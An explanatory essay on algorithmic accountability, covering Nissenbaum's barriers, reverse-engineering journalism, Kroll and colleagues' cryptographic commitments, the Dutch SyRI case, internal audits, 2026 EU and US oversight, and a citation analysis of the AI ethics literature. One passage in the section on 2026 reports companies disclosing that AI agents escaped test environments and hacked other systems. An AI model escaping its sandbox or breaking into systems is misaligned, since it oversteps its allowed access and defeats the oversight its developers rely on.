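Nissenbaum did not think that compensating victims was enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and she was one of those who drew attention back to answerability. An insurer could have compensated every Therac-25 patient without anyone explaining why the safety locks had been removed.

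The barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described still exist. Air Canada blamed the computer, her third barrier, when it said its chatbot was at fault. New European rules that treat software as a product are meant to remove the fourth, ownership without liability. The first, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute, has grown because a company may now build its product on another company's model, which a third company trained on data from millions of people.

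### The price of a stapler

Nissenbaum wrote mostly for engineers and lawmakers. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism, thought reporters could also help with accountability, and explained how in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2014). He thought algorithms have power because they rank, classify, connect and filter things that matter to people, and that the press should examine this power as it examines governments. For example, a police mug shot does the most damage when a search engine puts it at the top of the results for the person's name. Dozens of websites had started to republish American mug shots, which are public records but show only that someone was arrested, not convicted.

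Since companies seldom reveal their methods, Diakopoulos recommended reverse engineering, in which a reporter gives the system many different inputs, records the outputs and tries to infer the rule. *Algorithmic Accountability* discusses five cases, including a 2012 investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, which suspected that the office-supplies chain Staples was showing customers different prices online. The newspaper simulated visits from more than 42,000 American ZIP codes and checked the price of a stapler in each. People who lived near a rival's shop usually saw a lower price. Because those areas also had higher average incomes, richer customers tended to pay less.

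The reporters found the pattern without access to Staples's code. But they could not tell whether anyone at the company had noticed the effect on poorer customers, and they could only infer that the discounts were based on distance from a rival. Reverse engineering is also much easier when reporters can choose the inputs. ProPublica could not run invented defendants through COMPAS, so it had to work from real scores.

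One team of reporters told Nieman Lab (2018) that a secret algorithm with "very scary connotations" had turned out to be a simple linear model, which adds up a few weighted factors. In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos looked back on ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and wrote that a new specialism in algorithms was taking shape in journalism.

Journalists can ask questions and pass judgement, but they cannot compel an answer or punish anyone. They rely mainly on embarrassment, which sometimes works. In 2013, while *The New York Times* was preparing an article about mug-shot websites, Google changed its ranking so that those sites appeared lower. A credit agency has less reason to fear the public because it sells its scores to banks.

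### A map of six concerns

Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues (2016) tried to map all the ethical problems that algorithms raise in *The ethics of algorithms*, whereas reporters usually investigate one system at a time. They started from the idea that an algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, and that the conclusion leads to an action. Three of their six concerns are about the evidence, two are about the effects of the action, and the last is about finding the cause of a harm and the people responsible.

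| Concern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | A statistical pattern does not justify the action taken | In 2008 American Express cut a man's credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800, and told him that other customers of shops he used had repaid their debts badly |
| Inscrutable evidence | People cannot see how the data led to the conclusion | The Austrian credit agency would not properly explain the rejected phone customer's score |
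| Misguided evidence | The conclusion is no better than the data and assumptions behind it | A rural clinic adopts a program from a research hospital that assumes staff and equipment the clinic does not have |
| Unfair outcomes | The action treats one group worse than another | An advertisement for science careers reaches fewer women than men |
| Transformative effects | The system changes how people see the world, or how much they can decide or keep private | A woman who reveals nothing about her health still acquires a health profile, because the system knows about people who resemble her |
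| Traceability | Nobody can find the cause of a harm or who should answer for it | A false record passes through several data brokers until nobody can tell where it came from |

The distinctions are useful because each problem needs a different remedy. American Express's data about other shoppers may have been accurate, so better data would not have helped the man whose limit it cut. The advertisement is a real case from a 2019 paper by the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker. Its buyers wanted to reach men and women equally. But other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach young women, so a system that looked for the cheapest viewers showed it mostly to men. An auditor who looked only for prejudice in the data would have missed the cause.

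A single system can raise several of the concerns. COMPAS raises at least four, because it applied group statistics to individuals, its formula was secret, it learned from arrests instead of crimes, and it wrongly labelled more Black defendants than white ones as high risk. The map is therefore a good checklist, but it does not assign responsibility for each problem.

A few years later, some of the same researchers returned to the subject in *The Ethics of Algorithms*, by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues. They searched four databases for work published between November 2016 and March 2020. They found 4,891 papers, read 180 in full, and kept 118, to which they added 37 other articles and books. They retained all six concerns but wrote much more about solutions, such as the datasheet, a document that records where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for. They also admitted that the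 original map had not explicitly covered the use of algorithms for socially good purposes, which had become a subject of its own.

Under traceability they added "agency laundering", a term from the philosopher Alan Rubel and his colleagues for distancing oneself from a suspect action by blaming an algorithm. In 2017 ProPublica's reporters found that Facebook let advertisers target a category of users called "Jew hater". Facebook replied that algorithms had created the category from what users typed about themselves, and that it had never intended this. Both statements may be true, but Facebook had chosen to sell advertising through a system that nobody checked. Nissenbaum had already described using the computer as a scapegoat, but the new term makes it clearer who benefits from the excuse.

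Tsamados and colleagues concluded that the six categories still worked well. Their evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. They searched for articles that combined "algorithm" with words taken from the map, such as "traceability", "opacity", "fairness" and "autonomy", and such a search will mostly find papers that fit the categories.

### A sealed envelope for a computer program

Someone who suspects favouritism wants to know whether an organisation applied the same rule to her as to everybody else. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that the organisation can prove it did so while keeping the rule secret. They called this property "procedural regularity", meaning that the organisation fixed its rules in advance and applied them consistently.

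The team, which included computer scientists and lawyers, did not think publishing code would achieve this. Tax cheats could study the code to avoid an inspection. Even an honest taxpayer who understood every line could not tell whether the tax authority had used that code on her return.

The basic tool was the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. For example, a tax authority might use a secret program, *m*, to choose which returns to inspect.

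1. The authority picks a long random number, *r*, which will serve as the key to the envelope.
2. It puts *r* and *m* through a hash function, *H*. This is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, always of the same length. The result, *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), is the commitment.
3. The authority publishes *c* in a newspaper before any tax returns arrive.
4. If a taxpayer later sues, a court can order the authority to hand over *m* and *r*. The court puts them through *H* and checks that the result is *c*.

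The authority cannot substitute another program later, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different program and key that give the same *c*. Outsiders cannot work out the program from *c* either. The random number helps keep the contents secret. If the authority had hashed only the word "inspect" or "ignore", anyone could hash both words and see which result matched.

Until a court opens the envelope, though, a taxpayer knows only that it contains something. Kroll and colleagues therefore added a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not as he likes, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could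 only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, without telling him which ball is which colour.

In the tax case, the authority would publish three commitments for each taxpayer: *A* to the program, *B* to her data and *C* to the decision. It would also publish a zero-knowledge proof that running the program in *A* on the data in *B* gives the decision in *C*. If every taxpayer's proof refers to the same *A*, the authority used the same program for all of them. The authority could also prove limited facts about the program, such as that the decision would have been the same if the taxpayer had been of the other sex.

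Kroll and colleagues applied the method to the lottery through which the United States offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials rig it, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who assume they helped the American government. The lottery's software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw to check it. The team proposed deriving all the random numbers from one starting number, to which several independent organisations, or the applicants themselves, would contribute. The State Department would publish commitments to its program and to the applications, with a proof that running the program on those applications produced the announced result.

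The lottery also shows how little such a proof may establish. In 2011 the department had to cancel a draw because a programming error had caused most of the winners to come from people who applied in the first two days. A zero-knowledge proof would have shown that the department had followed its program, including the error. Kroll and colleagues were clear that their method does not show that a rule is correct, lawful or good policy. It also cannot by itself show that every entry belongs to a real applicant. With their method, an inspector could have rerun the draw and found the fault, but only if the department had designed the software for this from the beginning.

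Proving that a secret procedure was applied to everyone in the same way suits a lottery, where people mainly fear cheating, better than a risk score. Eric Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS had weighed his record, and such a proof would not have helped him much.

The amount of computing required was another obstacle. Researchers who devised zero-knowledge proofs about how a model was trained told the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that they still had to reduce it and extend the method beyond logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of model. Proofs about a model's use now need much less computing. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues proved, in under 15 minutes, that a language model with 13 billion parameters had calculated its output correctly, though that is rarely what people want to know about a language model.

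### Actors and forums

A proof is of little use unless somebody checks it and can act if the check fails. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, included both conditions in his 2007 definition of accountability. Under that definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes an annual ethics report is not accountable in this sense if nobody is entitled to question it.

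Wieringa, a researcher at Utrecht University, used Bovens's definition to organise the research on algorithms in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, a review presented at FAT* in January 2020. It covers 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018, 93 of which formed the core. Many of the articles discussed accountability without using the phrase "algorithmic accountability", so the search also had to include related subjects, such as the regulation of algorithms.

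Wieringa distinguished three roles for actors. Decision-makers order a system and specify its purpose, developers build it, and users work with it. They may belong to different organisations, as when a city buys software from a company, and it can then be unclear who should make important choices. For instance, any program for detecting benefit fraud will flag some innocent people and miss some guilty ones. Somebody has to decide how many wrongly flagged people are acceptable, but customers often leave this out of their specifications, so a programmer may decide it without realising that it is a moral question.

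Bovens listed five types of forum: political (such as a parliament), legal (such as a court), administrative (such as an auditor or inspector), professional (the actor's peers) and social (such as citizens and charities). Each needs a different kind of account. Wieringa found that many authors wanted new administrative bodies to supervise algorithms but few had worked out what those bodies should look like.

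An accountability relationship has three phases: the actor informs the forum, the two discuss the matter, and the forum imposes any consequences. One phase can be strong while another is weak. For example, a company may give thousands of documents to a regulator that has no power to penalize it.

Wieringa argued that the account should cover a system's whole life, from the decision to build it to its maintenance, and explain who made it and why, and whom it affects. Technical explanations such as LIME's cover only a small part of this. They may show which words counted against an email, but not why a company wanted the filter or who decided that it worked well enough. Wieringa also distinguished accountability, which requires the actor to come forward and explain, from transparency, which leaves people to look for themselves.

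This model makes it easy to see which part of an arrangement is missing. But Wieringa's definition of algorithmic accountability, a "networked account" that many actors owe to many forums, could recreate Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. If a dozen people each owe part of the account, each can say that someone else should answer the awkward question. Wieringa suggests that systems with serious effects on people should get the fullest accounts. This would limit the work involved, but someone still has to be in charge of the whole account.

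### How the Netherlands dealt with SyRI

The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI (System Risk Indication) is a good test of the model because it was brought before almost every type of forum that Bovens described. It combined government records about people's work, taxes, debts, education, benefits, health insurance and much else to produce a list of people whom officials might investigate for fraud. Municipalities used it from 2015, and only in what the state called "problem neighbourhoods", which had high rates of poverty, crime and unemployment. The government described it as "a simple decision tree", but the law permitted other techniques and outsiders could not check which ones it used.

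| Forum | What it had to go on | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Authority and Council of State (administrative) | The draft rules | The government had not shown that so much intrusion was justified | The government made some changes but left the main objections largely unanswered |
| Parliament (political) | The proposal, and the advice against it | Both chambers passed it without a debate | SyRI went ahead |
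| A coalition of privacy groups and individuals (social) | Partial answers to a freedom-of-information request | The system violated people's rights | Publicity, and a lawsuit in March 2018 |
| The district court in The Hague (legal) | Arguments from both sides, but not the risk model | The rules breached the right to private life | In February 2020 the court declared them not binding |

Parliament was the most powerful of these forums and failed most clearly. It could have rejected the plan or demanded answers, and two official bodies had already told it what was wrong. The privacy coalition had very little power of its own, but it knew how to use a more powerful forum. Members of parliament started asking questions once the lawsuit attracted attention.

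Four municipalities started five SyRI projects between them and cancelled three. The Eindhoven team had so much trouble with the data that it worked around the system for half of its investigation and did not use it at all for the other half. The final report from Capelle aan den IJssel said that SyRI had revealed nothing officials had not already found by other means, and that nobody had followed up its leads.

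The consequences were also limited. The judges accepted that the state had a pressing need to fight fraud, but found that SyRI's rules did not balance this aim fairly against people's privacy. The government did not appeal, but said it would learn from the case and create a new system. The decision protected people in future, but the judges did not identify anyone who should have acted differently. In a separate scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that took nationality into account. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021, but by then many families had been in debt for years.

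Deborah Johnson argues that the debate on algorithmic accountability concentrates on algorithms and their opacity, which reflects too narrow an idea of accountability. She describes accountability as a social practice made up of actors, forums, and shared beliefs and norms. People who accept her view would spend less effort on making algorithms transparent and more on deciding who has a duty to answer for them, and on building institutions that expect an answer.

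Parliament's failure supports Johnson's argument. Members could have asked, without seeing SyRI's code, why the government wanted to combine so many records about poor neighbourhoods, but they did not. The court also reached its decision without seeing the risk model. But opacity still mattered in this case. Residents could not contest a risk score they did not know they had, and the judges counted the lack of transparency heavily against the state. Secrecy is one way to refuse to give an account, so a reformer who takes Johnson's advice still has to deal with it.

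### Companies that audit themselves

By the time the court ruled, SyRI had existed for five years. An audit, which tests an algorithm's behaviour or development against a stated standard, can take place before anybody is hurt. In "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", which appeared at the same conference as Wieringa's review, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, described how a company could audit its own product before launch. They borrowed ideas from aviation and medicine, where engineers routinely list the ways in which each part might fail. One of their imaginary examples was a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The audit has five stages:

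1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for, which of the company's ethical principles apply and what harm the product might do. The booth might work badly for some groups of customers, for example.
2. Mapping: they find out who is building the product, who made the important decisions and whom the product will affect.
3. Collecting artefacts: they gather the documents that the developers should have produced, including a datasheet for the training photographs and a "model card" that reports how well the program works for different groups.
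4. Testing: they try to make the product fail, and rate each risk by how likely and how serious it is.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and help to decide whether it should fix the product, launch it or abandon it.

The documents matter as much as the tests, because they record who knew what and when. Such a record would have helped the investigators of the Tempe crash, who had to reconstruct how Uber came to delay the car's braking by a second.

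The obvious objection to internal auditing is that the company judges itself. In Bovens's terms, the forum is part of the actor, and the actor's managers decide whether there will be consequences. Raji and colleagues recognised that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and they did not offer their process as a replacement for outside scrutiny. The departures of two of them from Google show how exposed internal auditors are. Timnit Gebru left in the dispute over language models before the end of 2020. In February 2021 the company dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Gebru, saying that she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

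Independent review does not solve the problem if the company can end it. Tsamados and colleagues mention the independent panel that reviewed the work of DeepMind Health, a British medical AI business. The panel had unrestricted access to the company until 2019, when Google disbanded the panel while taking over the business.

Internal auditors can examine the training data and delay a launch, which outsiders cannot do. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, could test face-analysis programs for "Gender Shades" only once the programs were on sale. The two kinds of audit work best together, since an outside auditor can use the file that the internal one has compiled.

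### Who can force an answer in 2026?

New York City was one of the first places to make outside audits compulsory. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish the results. The auditor compares the tool's selection rates by sex and race, much as in the four-fifths rule. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers' websites in 2024 and found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The public therefore cannot tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the rules.

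Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Commission can therefore obtain information, reach a judgement and impose serious consequences, as Bovens's definition requires of a forum. These powers would not have stopped SyRI, because it was a special-purpose tool. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, and national authorities do most of the enforcing.

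The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission, Europe's strongest forum, cannot question companies about some of the most dangerous work until a product is ready for sale.

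The United States has relied on promises from companies. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments follow from a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work before they know which standards to apply.

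Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances. The energy company Enron hid huge debts in accounts that its auditor approved. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and punish those who do poor work. An AI company that ignored its new auditor would be breaking a promise but might not be breaking the law.

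## Which works became foundational, judging by citations?

Researchers who study algorithms in society most often cite work on opacity, discrimination and the limits of transparency. Researchers who ask whether machines can be moral agents have their own standard works, including Floridi and Sanders's 2004 paper and Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*. The two groups seem to share few of these works. Citations are much better evidence of which works researchers refer to than of what they think of those works.

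### Counting, co-citation and co-authorship

A work's citation count is the number of later works that list it in their references. Co-citation analysis, which the information scientist Henry Small proposed in 1973, identifies works that appear together in the same reference lists. Co-authorship analysis links people who have written together, regardless of what they cite. The five papers below are invented, but the works they cite are real.

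| Paper | Authors | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben | Floridi and Sanders; Matthias |
| 2 | Ana and Carl | Floridi and Sanders; Matthias |
| 3 | Dora and Emil | Burrell; Kroll and colleagues |
| 4 | Dora and Fay | Burrell; Kroll and colleagues |
| 5 | Gus | Matthias; Burrell |

Matthias and Burrell have three citations each, and the other two works have two each. Two papers cite Floridi and Sanders together with Matthias, two cite Burrell together with Kroll, and one cites Matthias together with Burrell. These links form two clusters, one about moral responsibility and the other about opacity and accountability, connected only by Paper 5. The network of authors has no such connection. Nobody in Ana's group has written with anybody in Dora's, and Gus, who connected the two subjects, has no co-authors.

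Researchers often use modularity, *Q*, to measure how cleanly a network divides into clusters. It is the share of links that fall inside clusters, minus the share that would fall inside them by chance. In the example, four of the five links are inside a cluster (0.8). Each cluster has half of the link ends, so chance would put half the links inside clusters (0.5), and *Q* = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If Gus had never written Paper 5, all four remaining links would be inside a cluster and *Q* would rise to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *Q* therefore rises when people stop citing work in the other cluster.

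### How often people cite the best-known papers

Citation counts can be compared only if they come from the same database at about the same time. Google Scholar includes theses and unpublished papers that Scopus, a commercial index, mostly leaves out. PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, listed 10 citations in January 2025 for Wallach's article on building moral decision-making into computers, but its counts come largely from philosophy, and many of Wallach's readers are engineers.

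Exaly, a website that ranks research by citations, allows a fair comparison within *Big Data & Society*, the journal that published both Burrell's paper on opacity and the 2016 "ethics of algorithms" map. The table gives Exaly's May 2024 figures for these two papers and five others from the journal. The five are Rob Kitchin's essay on how big data changes research, Min Kyung Lee's study of how people react to algorithmic decisions, an article by Heike Felzmann and colleagues on legal requirements for transparency, a complaint by Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues that AI ethics had become toothless, and a research agenda for "algorithmic governance" by John Danaher and colleagues.

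| Article | Published | Citations | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchin on big data | 2014 | 1,240 | 124 |
| Burrell on opacity | 2016 | 1,074 | 134 |
| The "ethics of algorithms" map | 2016 | 983 | 123 |
| Lee on reactions to algorithms | 2018 | 450 | 75 |
| Felzmann and colleagues on transparency | 2019 | 142 | 28 |
| Danaher and colleagues on governance | 2017 | 137 | 20 |
| Rességuier and Rodrigues on AI ethics | 2020 | 91 | 23 |

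Kitchin's article has the highest total, but Burrell's has the most citations per year. By that measure, Rességuier and Rodrigues's article also moves ahead of Danaher's, which had been out for three years longer. Adjusting for age doesn't close the gap between the two papers from 2016 and most of the others. All these totals have grown since they were counted, and the order may have changed.

The table doesn't cover the debate on moral agency because philosophers conduct it outside *Big Data & Society*. Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* had 716 Scopus citations in March 2026, according to the University of Hertfordshire's record. That is about 33 a year over 22 years, or about a quarter of Burrell's rate, though the comparison is imprecise because the counts come from different databases.

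Dividing citations by age is also a little unfair to old papers, since citations don't always arrive steadily. For example, Harris looked at five of Floridi's most influential publications on information ethics, his theory that even objects made of information have some moral claim on us. They averaged only 15 citations a year in their first five years, but had 2,037 between them on Google Scholar by 2021. Floridi and Sanders likewise published when few people worked on the subject, so hardly anyone could cite them.

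### Five studies of the literature

A canon is a set of works that everyone in a field is expected to know. Citation counts alone cannot show whether a field has one, because a work's thousand citations may all come from one part of the field. Several researchers have therefore studied who cites whom, or who works with whom.

Bakiner (2022), in *What do academics say about artificial intelligence ethics?*, asked whether AI ethics was a coherent field. Barreno-Alcalde, Delso-Vicente and Rivera-Heredia (2026), in *Algorithmic ethics in corporate contexts*, mapped research on algorithms in companies and other organisations. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, examined a conference to which they belonged. Harris's history of research on AI rights, for the think tank Sentience Institute, included a count of names and phrases. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!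 Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared AI ethics with AI safety, by which they meant research on keeping very capable systems under control.

| Study | Material | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakiner | 221 articles in medicine, law, science and engineering, and business | Counts of terms, and a network of cited authors | Very few shared citations |
| Barreno-Alcalde and colleagues | 1,437 journal articles, 2015 to 2025 | Co-citation | 12 well-separated clusters |
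| Laufer and colleagues | FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021, and papers that cite them or that they cite | Direct citation | Large groups on fairness, explanation and accountability |
| Harris | 270 works on AI rights | Keyword searches | Floridi's name in 80 works, "machine ethics" in 70 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 conference papers, 2020 to 2025 | Co-authorship | 83 per cent of collaborations within one field |

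### Does AI ethics have a canon?

Bakiner thought it was too early to speak of an academic field. The articles under review came from a search on 6 May 2022 for phrases such as "AI ethics" and "responsible AI". Researchers from different disciplines often named the same problems and remedies but meant different things by them, and few mentioned any major philosophical tradition. The articles were most alike in rarely giving prominence to poverty, global inequality, gender inequality or the exploitation of workers. Most researchers seemed unaware of others doing similar work.

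Barreno-Alcalde and colleagues, by contrast, described a field with a robust structure. The references in the 1,437 articles they studied formed a network of 873 works, of which 682 were connected, directly or through other works. These 682 fell into 12 clusters, with a high modularity of 0.726. The largest cluster, with 108 works, was about "algorithmic management", meaning software that supervises and assesses employees. Others dealt with AI ethics, explainable AI, bias and data protection.

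These results conflict less than they seem to. Modularity is high when researchers cite mostly within their own cluster, as Bakiner would expect of people working in isolation. The network is also very sparse. Barreno-Alcalde and colleagues found links between only 2,986 of the 380,628 possible pairs among its 873 works, less than 1 per cent. Specialists who ignored each other would also produce the clear separation between clusters that the team took as a sign of maturity.

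Some of the remaining difference comes from the methods. Barreno-Alcalde's software kept only the better-cited references from each year, so a work that almost nobody else cited had little chance of appearing on the map. Bakiner's conclusion is based on those rarely cited works. Bakiner also chose four groups of disciplines that seldom cite one another on any subject. A surgeon writing about AI will mostly cite medical journals, but this doesn't show that philosophers of AI have no standard works.

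The field may also have changed between the two searches. Barreno-Alcalde's collection has fewer than 50 articles for each year before 2020 but 477 for 2025, even though the team searched in August. A third of the articles are therefore too recent for Bakiner to have seen. People who entered the field after 2022 could learn what to cite from the many reviews already published.

The team also measured the silhouette value, which compares a work's average distance from the rest of its own cluster with its average distance from the nearest other cluster. If those distances are 0.2 and 0.8, the value is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. The maximum is 1, and the 12 clusters averaged 0.894. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 abstracts about bias in AI, sorted papers by subject area and compared their wording instead of their references. Its silhouette value was 0.26. The studies cover different papers,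 so the difference is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Bakiner's finding that researchers use much the same vocabulary while citing different people.

The cluster names can also be misleading, because the software picks them from words that are unusually common in each cluster. The cluster named "social media" is one of the main collections of work on accountability. Its 87 works include Kroll and colleagues' proposal for proving that an organisation followed its own rules, Selbst and Powles's defence of a right to explanation, and Rebecca Wexler's criticism of trade secrets in criminal trials.

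AI ethics seems to have several small canons. Lawyers who write about automated decisions are expected to know Barocas and Selbst, and philosophers who write about artificial moral agents are expected to know Floridi and Sanders, but neither group has to know the other's canon.

People also build canons by compiling reading lists. The Social Media Collective, a group of social scientists at Microsoft, published one on algorithms that covered sociology, anthropology, law and several other subjects. It was meant to record interest in algorithms outside computer science, so it includes little work by computer scientists. A student who started there would learn a lot about how algorithms affect society but might never encounter the proofs that risk scores cannot satisfy every standard of fairness.

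### The works that connect the clusters

In the invented example, the only route from Floridi and Sanders to Kroll runs through Matthias and Burrell. Network researchers measure this kind of position by betweenness centrality, which is the share of the shortest routes between other works that pass through a given one. Barreno-Alcalde and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as high, and five works reached that level:

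- Mike Ananny's 2016 article on the ethics of algorithms (0.22)
- C. W. Anderson's 2013 article on the sociology of computational journalism (0.14)
- Ananny and Crawford's article on the limits of transparency (0.13)
- Barocas and Selbst's article on discrimination law (0.13)
- ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS (0.12)

None of these works is about whether a machine can be a moral agent. Neither Burrell's paper nor the 2016 map is among them, though both are very highly cited, so the most cited works are not necessarily the foundational ones.

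Journalism is surprisingly prominent. Ananny and Anderson both study the news media, and ProPublica's reporters work in it. One explanation is that journalism scholars noticed early on that algorithms were taking over editors' decisions, and other researchers later built on their work. A less flattering explanation is that the map has an old and very close-knit cluster of 70 works on "robot journalism", and any work that links such a cluster to the rest of the map will score highly, whatever its place in the wider debate. In the example, Matthias's and Burrell's high centrality depends entirely on Gus. Ananny's score probably depends on more than one paper, but it measures his article's position in the network, not its quality or influence.

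ProPublica's place on the list is more impressive because it published no journal article and its reporters had no academic reputation to attract citations. Their result was important, and anyone could download their data.

### What FAccT's authors rely on

Laufer and colleagues studied the accountability literature through its main conference, FAccT. They took the papers from its first four years, added every paper that cited or was cited by them, and used an algorithm to divide this network into groups with many citations within them and few between them. Because their databases were incomplete, they repeated the analysis with another database.

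The most-cited paper in the group on explanation was the paper that introduced LIME, and in the group on computer vision it was "Gender Shades". In the group on fairness, it was a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who proposed comparing error rates across groups of people. In a large group that combined social science, ethics and accountability, the most-cited paper was by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, who warned that computer scientists lose sight of the social setting when they reduce fairness to a property of a program.

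This is a recognisable canon, but it is weighted towards fairness. When the team read and classified the conference papers, 69 per cent dealt with fairness and 26 per cent with accountability. (A paper could count towards both.) The work on accountability was mostly about how companies might check themselves, and included little about regulation or how to enforce it. Accountability became a more common subject each year.

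The method can also promote works that have nothing to do with ethics. The leading paper in the group on recommender systems, by Yehuda Koren and colleagues, explains how to predict which products a customer will like. Researchers cite it because they use the technique. Later work builds on it, so it is foundational in that sense, but a history of ethical debate could leave it out.

### Do machine ethicists and accountability scholars cite each other?

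The best way to find out how much the accountability and machine ethics literatures cite each other would be to count references in both directions. This would mean counting references to machine ethics in the main works on accountability, and references to accountability works in machine ethics papers published after 2016, since earlier papers could not have cited Burrell. None of the five studies did this, although they contain some indirect evidence.

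Laufer and colleagues' network included everything that FAccT papers cited, so if those papers had regularly cited machine ethics, it should be visible there. None of the ten largest groups was about machine ethics, though a smaller one might have been. One of the 60 people who answered the team's survey complained of a "lack of integration between FAccT and philosophical community", and blamed the technical nature of the conference's work. This is one person's opinion, and only 6.5 per cent of those invited replied.

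Barreno-Alcalde's 12 clusters do not include one on artificial moral agents either, but this is weaker evidence. The team searched for articles that mentioned business, the workplace or something similar, and few philosophers mention these when they discuss whether a robot can be blamed. Some machine ethicists appear on the map anyway. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz's criticism of moral Turing tests is in a cluster of only seven works. Alan Winfield appears in the much larger cluster on AI ethics, though for a paper with Marina Jirotka on how organisations should govern AI rather than for his work on robots.

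The two literatures overlap on the subject of responsibility. Mittelstadt and colleagues, in their 2016 map, cited Matthias for the point that blame requires control. Floridi's 2016 article on how responsibility can be shared among many people and machines cites Floridi and Sanders, according to PhilArchive, and belongs to Barreno-Alcalde's cluster on AI ethics. From there, a reader can follow the references from corporate governance to artificial moral agents in two steps.

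Floridi accounts for a good part of this connection. He co-wrote the best-known argument that machines can be moral agents, the 2016 map, and the paper arguing that European law contains no right to explanation. He is also among the most productive authors in Barreno-Alcalde's collection. If the two literatures are connected largely because he wrote for both, other researchers in each may still know little about work in the other.

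By contrast, Bakiner's own reference list includes Floridi and Sanders, Wallach and Allen, the Andersons, and Ryan Tonkens, who asked whether Kant would permit a Kantian machine, but it omits Burrell and the 2016 map. A scholar surveying "AI ethics" in 2022 could therefore treat machine ethics as part of the subject and leave out two of the most-cited papers on algorithms. One explanation is that both papers have "algorithms" rather than "AI" in their titles, so a search for "AI ethics" can easily miss them.

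All this suggests that the two literatures are separate, though they share some writing about responsibility. The dispute over what makes something a moral agent seems to have had little effect on people who study credit scores and courts, and they can do most of their work without settling it.

Machine ethics has had more influence on the study of AI rights. The phrase "machine ethics" appeared in 70 of Harris's 270 texts, Wallach's name in 60 and Anderson's in 59. The name of Asimov, whose Three Laws the field set out to replace, appeared in 71. J. Storrs Hall's early essay "Ethics for Machines" appeared in only eight.

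Harris did not check the hits by hand, and "Anderson" is a common name, so some of the 59 texts may refer to neither Michael nor Susan Leigh Anderson. Unlike counting references, counting words picks up ideas that people discuss without citing anybody. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, used the same approach to trace ethical terms through the history of leading AI conferences and journals. Counting words can show how common a subject is, but not where people got their ideas about it.

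### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy signal. Researchers may cite a paper they have barely read, while writing one together usually requires direct contact. They used keywords and a language model to select papers about ethics or safety from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, including FAccT and AIES. They then scored each author by how many keywords in that person's papers belonged to ethics and how many to safety, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

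In the study, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Its other figures imply that about 47 per cent of collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36 per cent joined two ethics researchers, and 17 per cent joined one of each. If researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, about half the collaborations would have been between the two fields.

The real preference for one's own side is probably weaker than this, because the method creates some of the separation. A paper that links two people also helps determine which side each of them is on. If Ana has written only about safety, for example, all her co-authors have also written about safety, so none of them can be classified as a pure ethics researcher. A better test would classify authors by the papers they wrote without each other, then look at who worked with whom.

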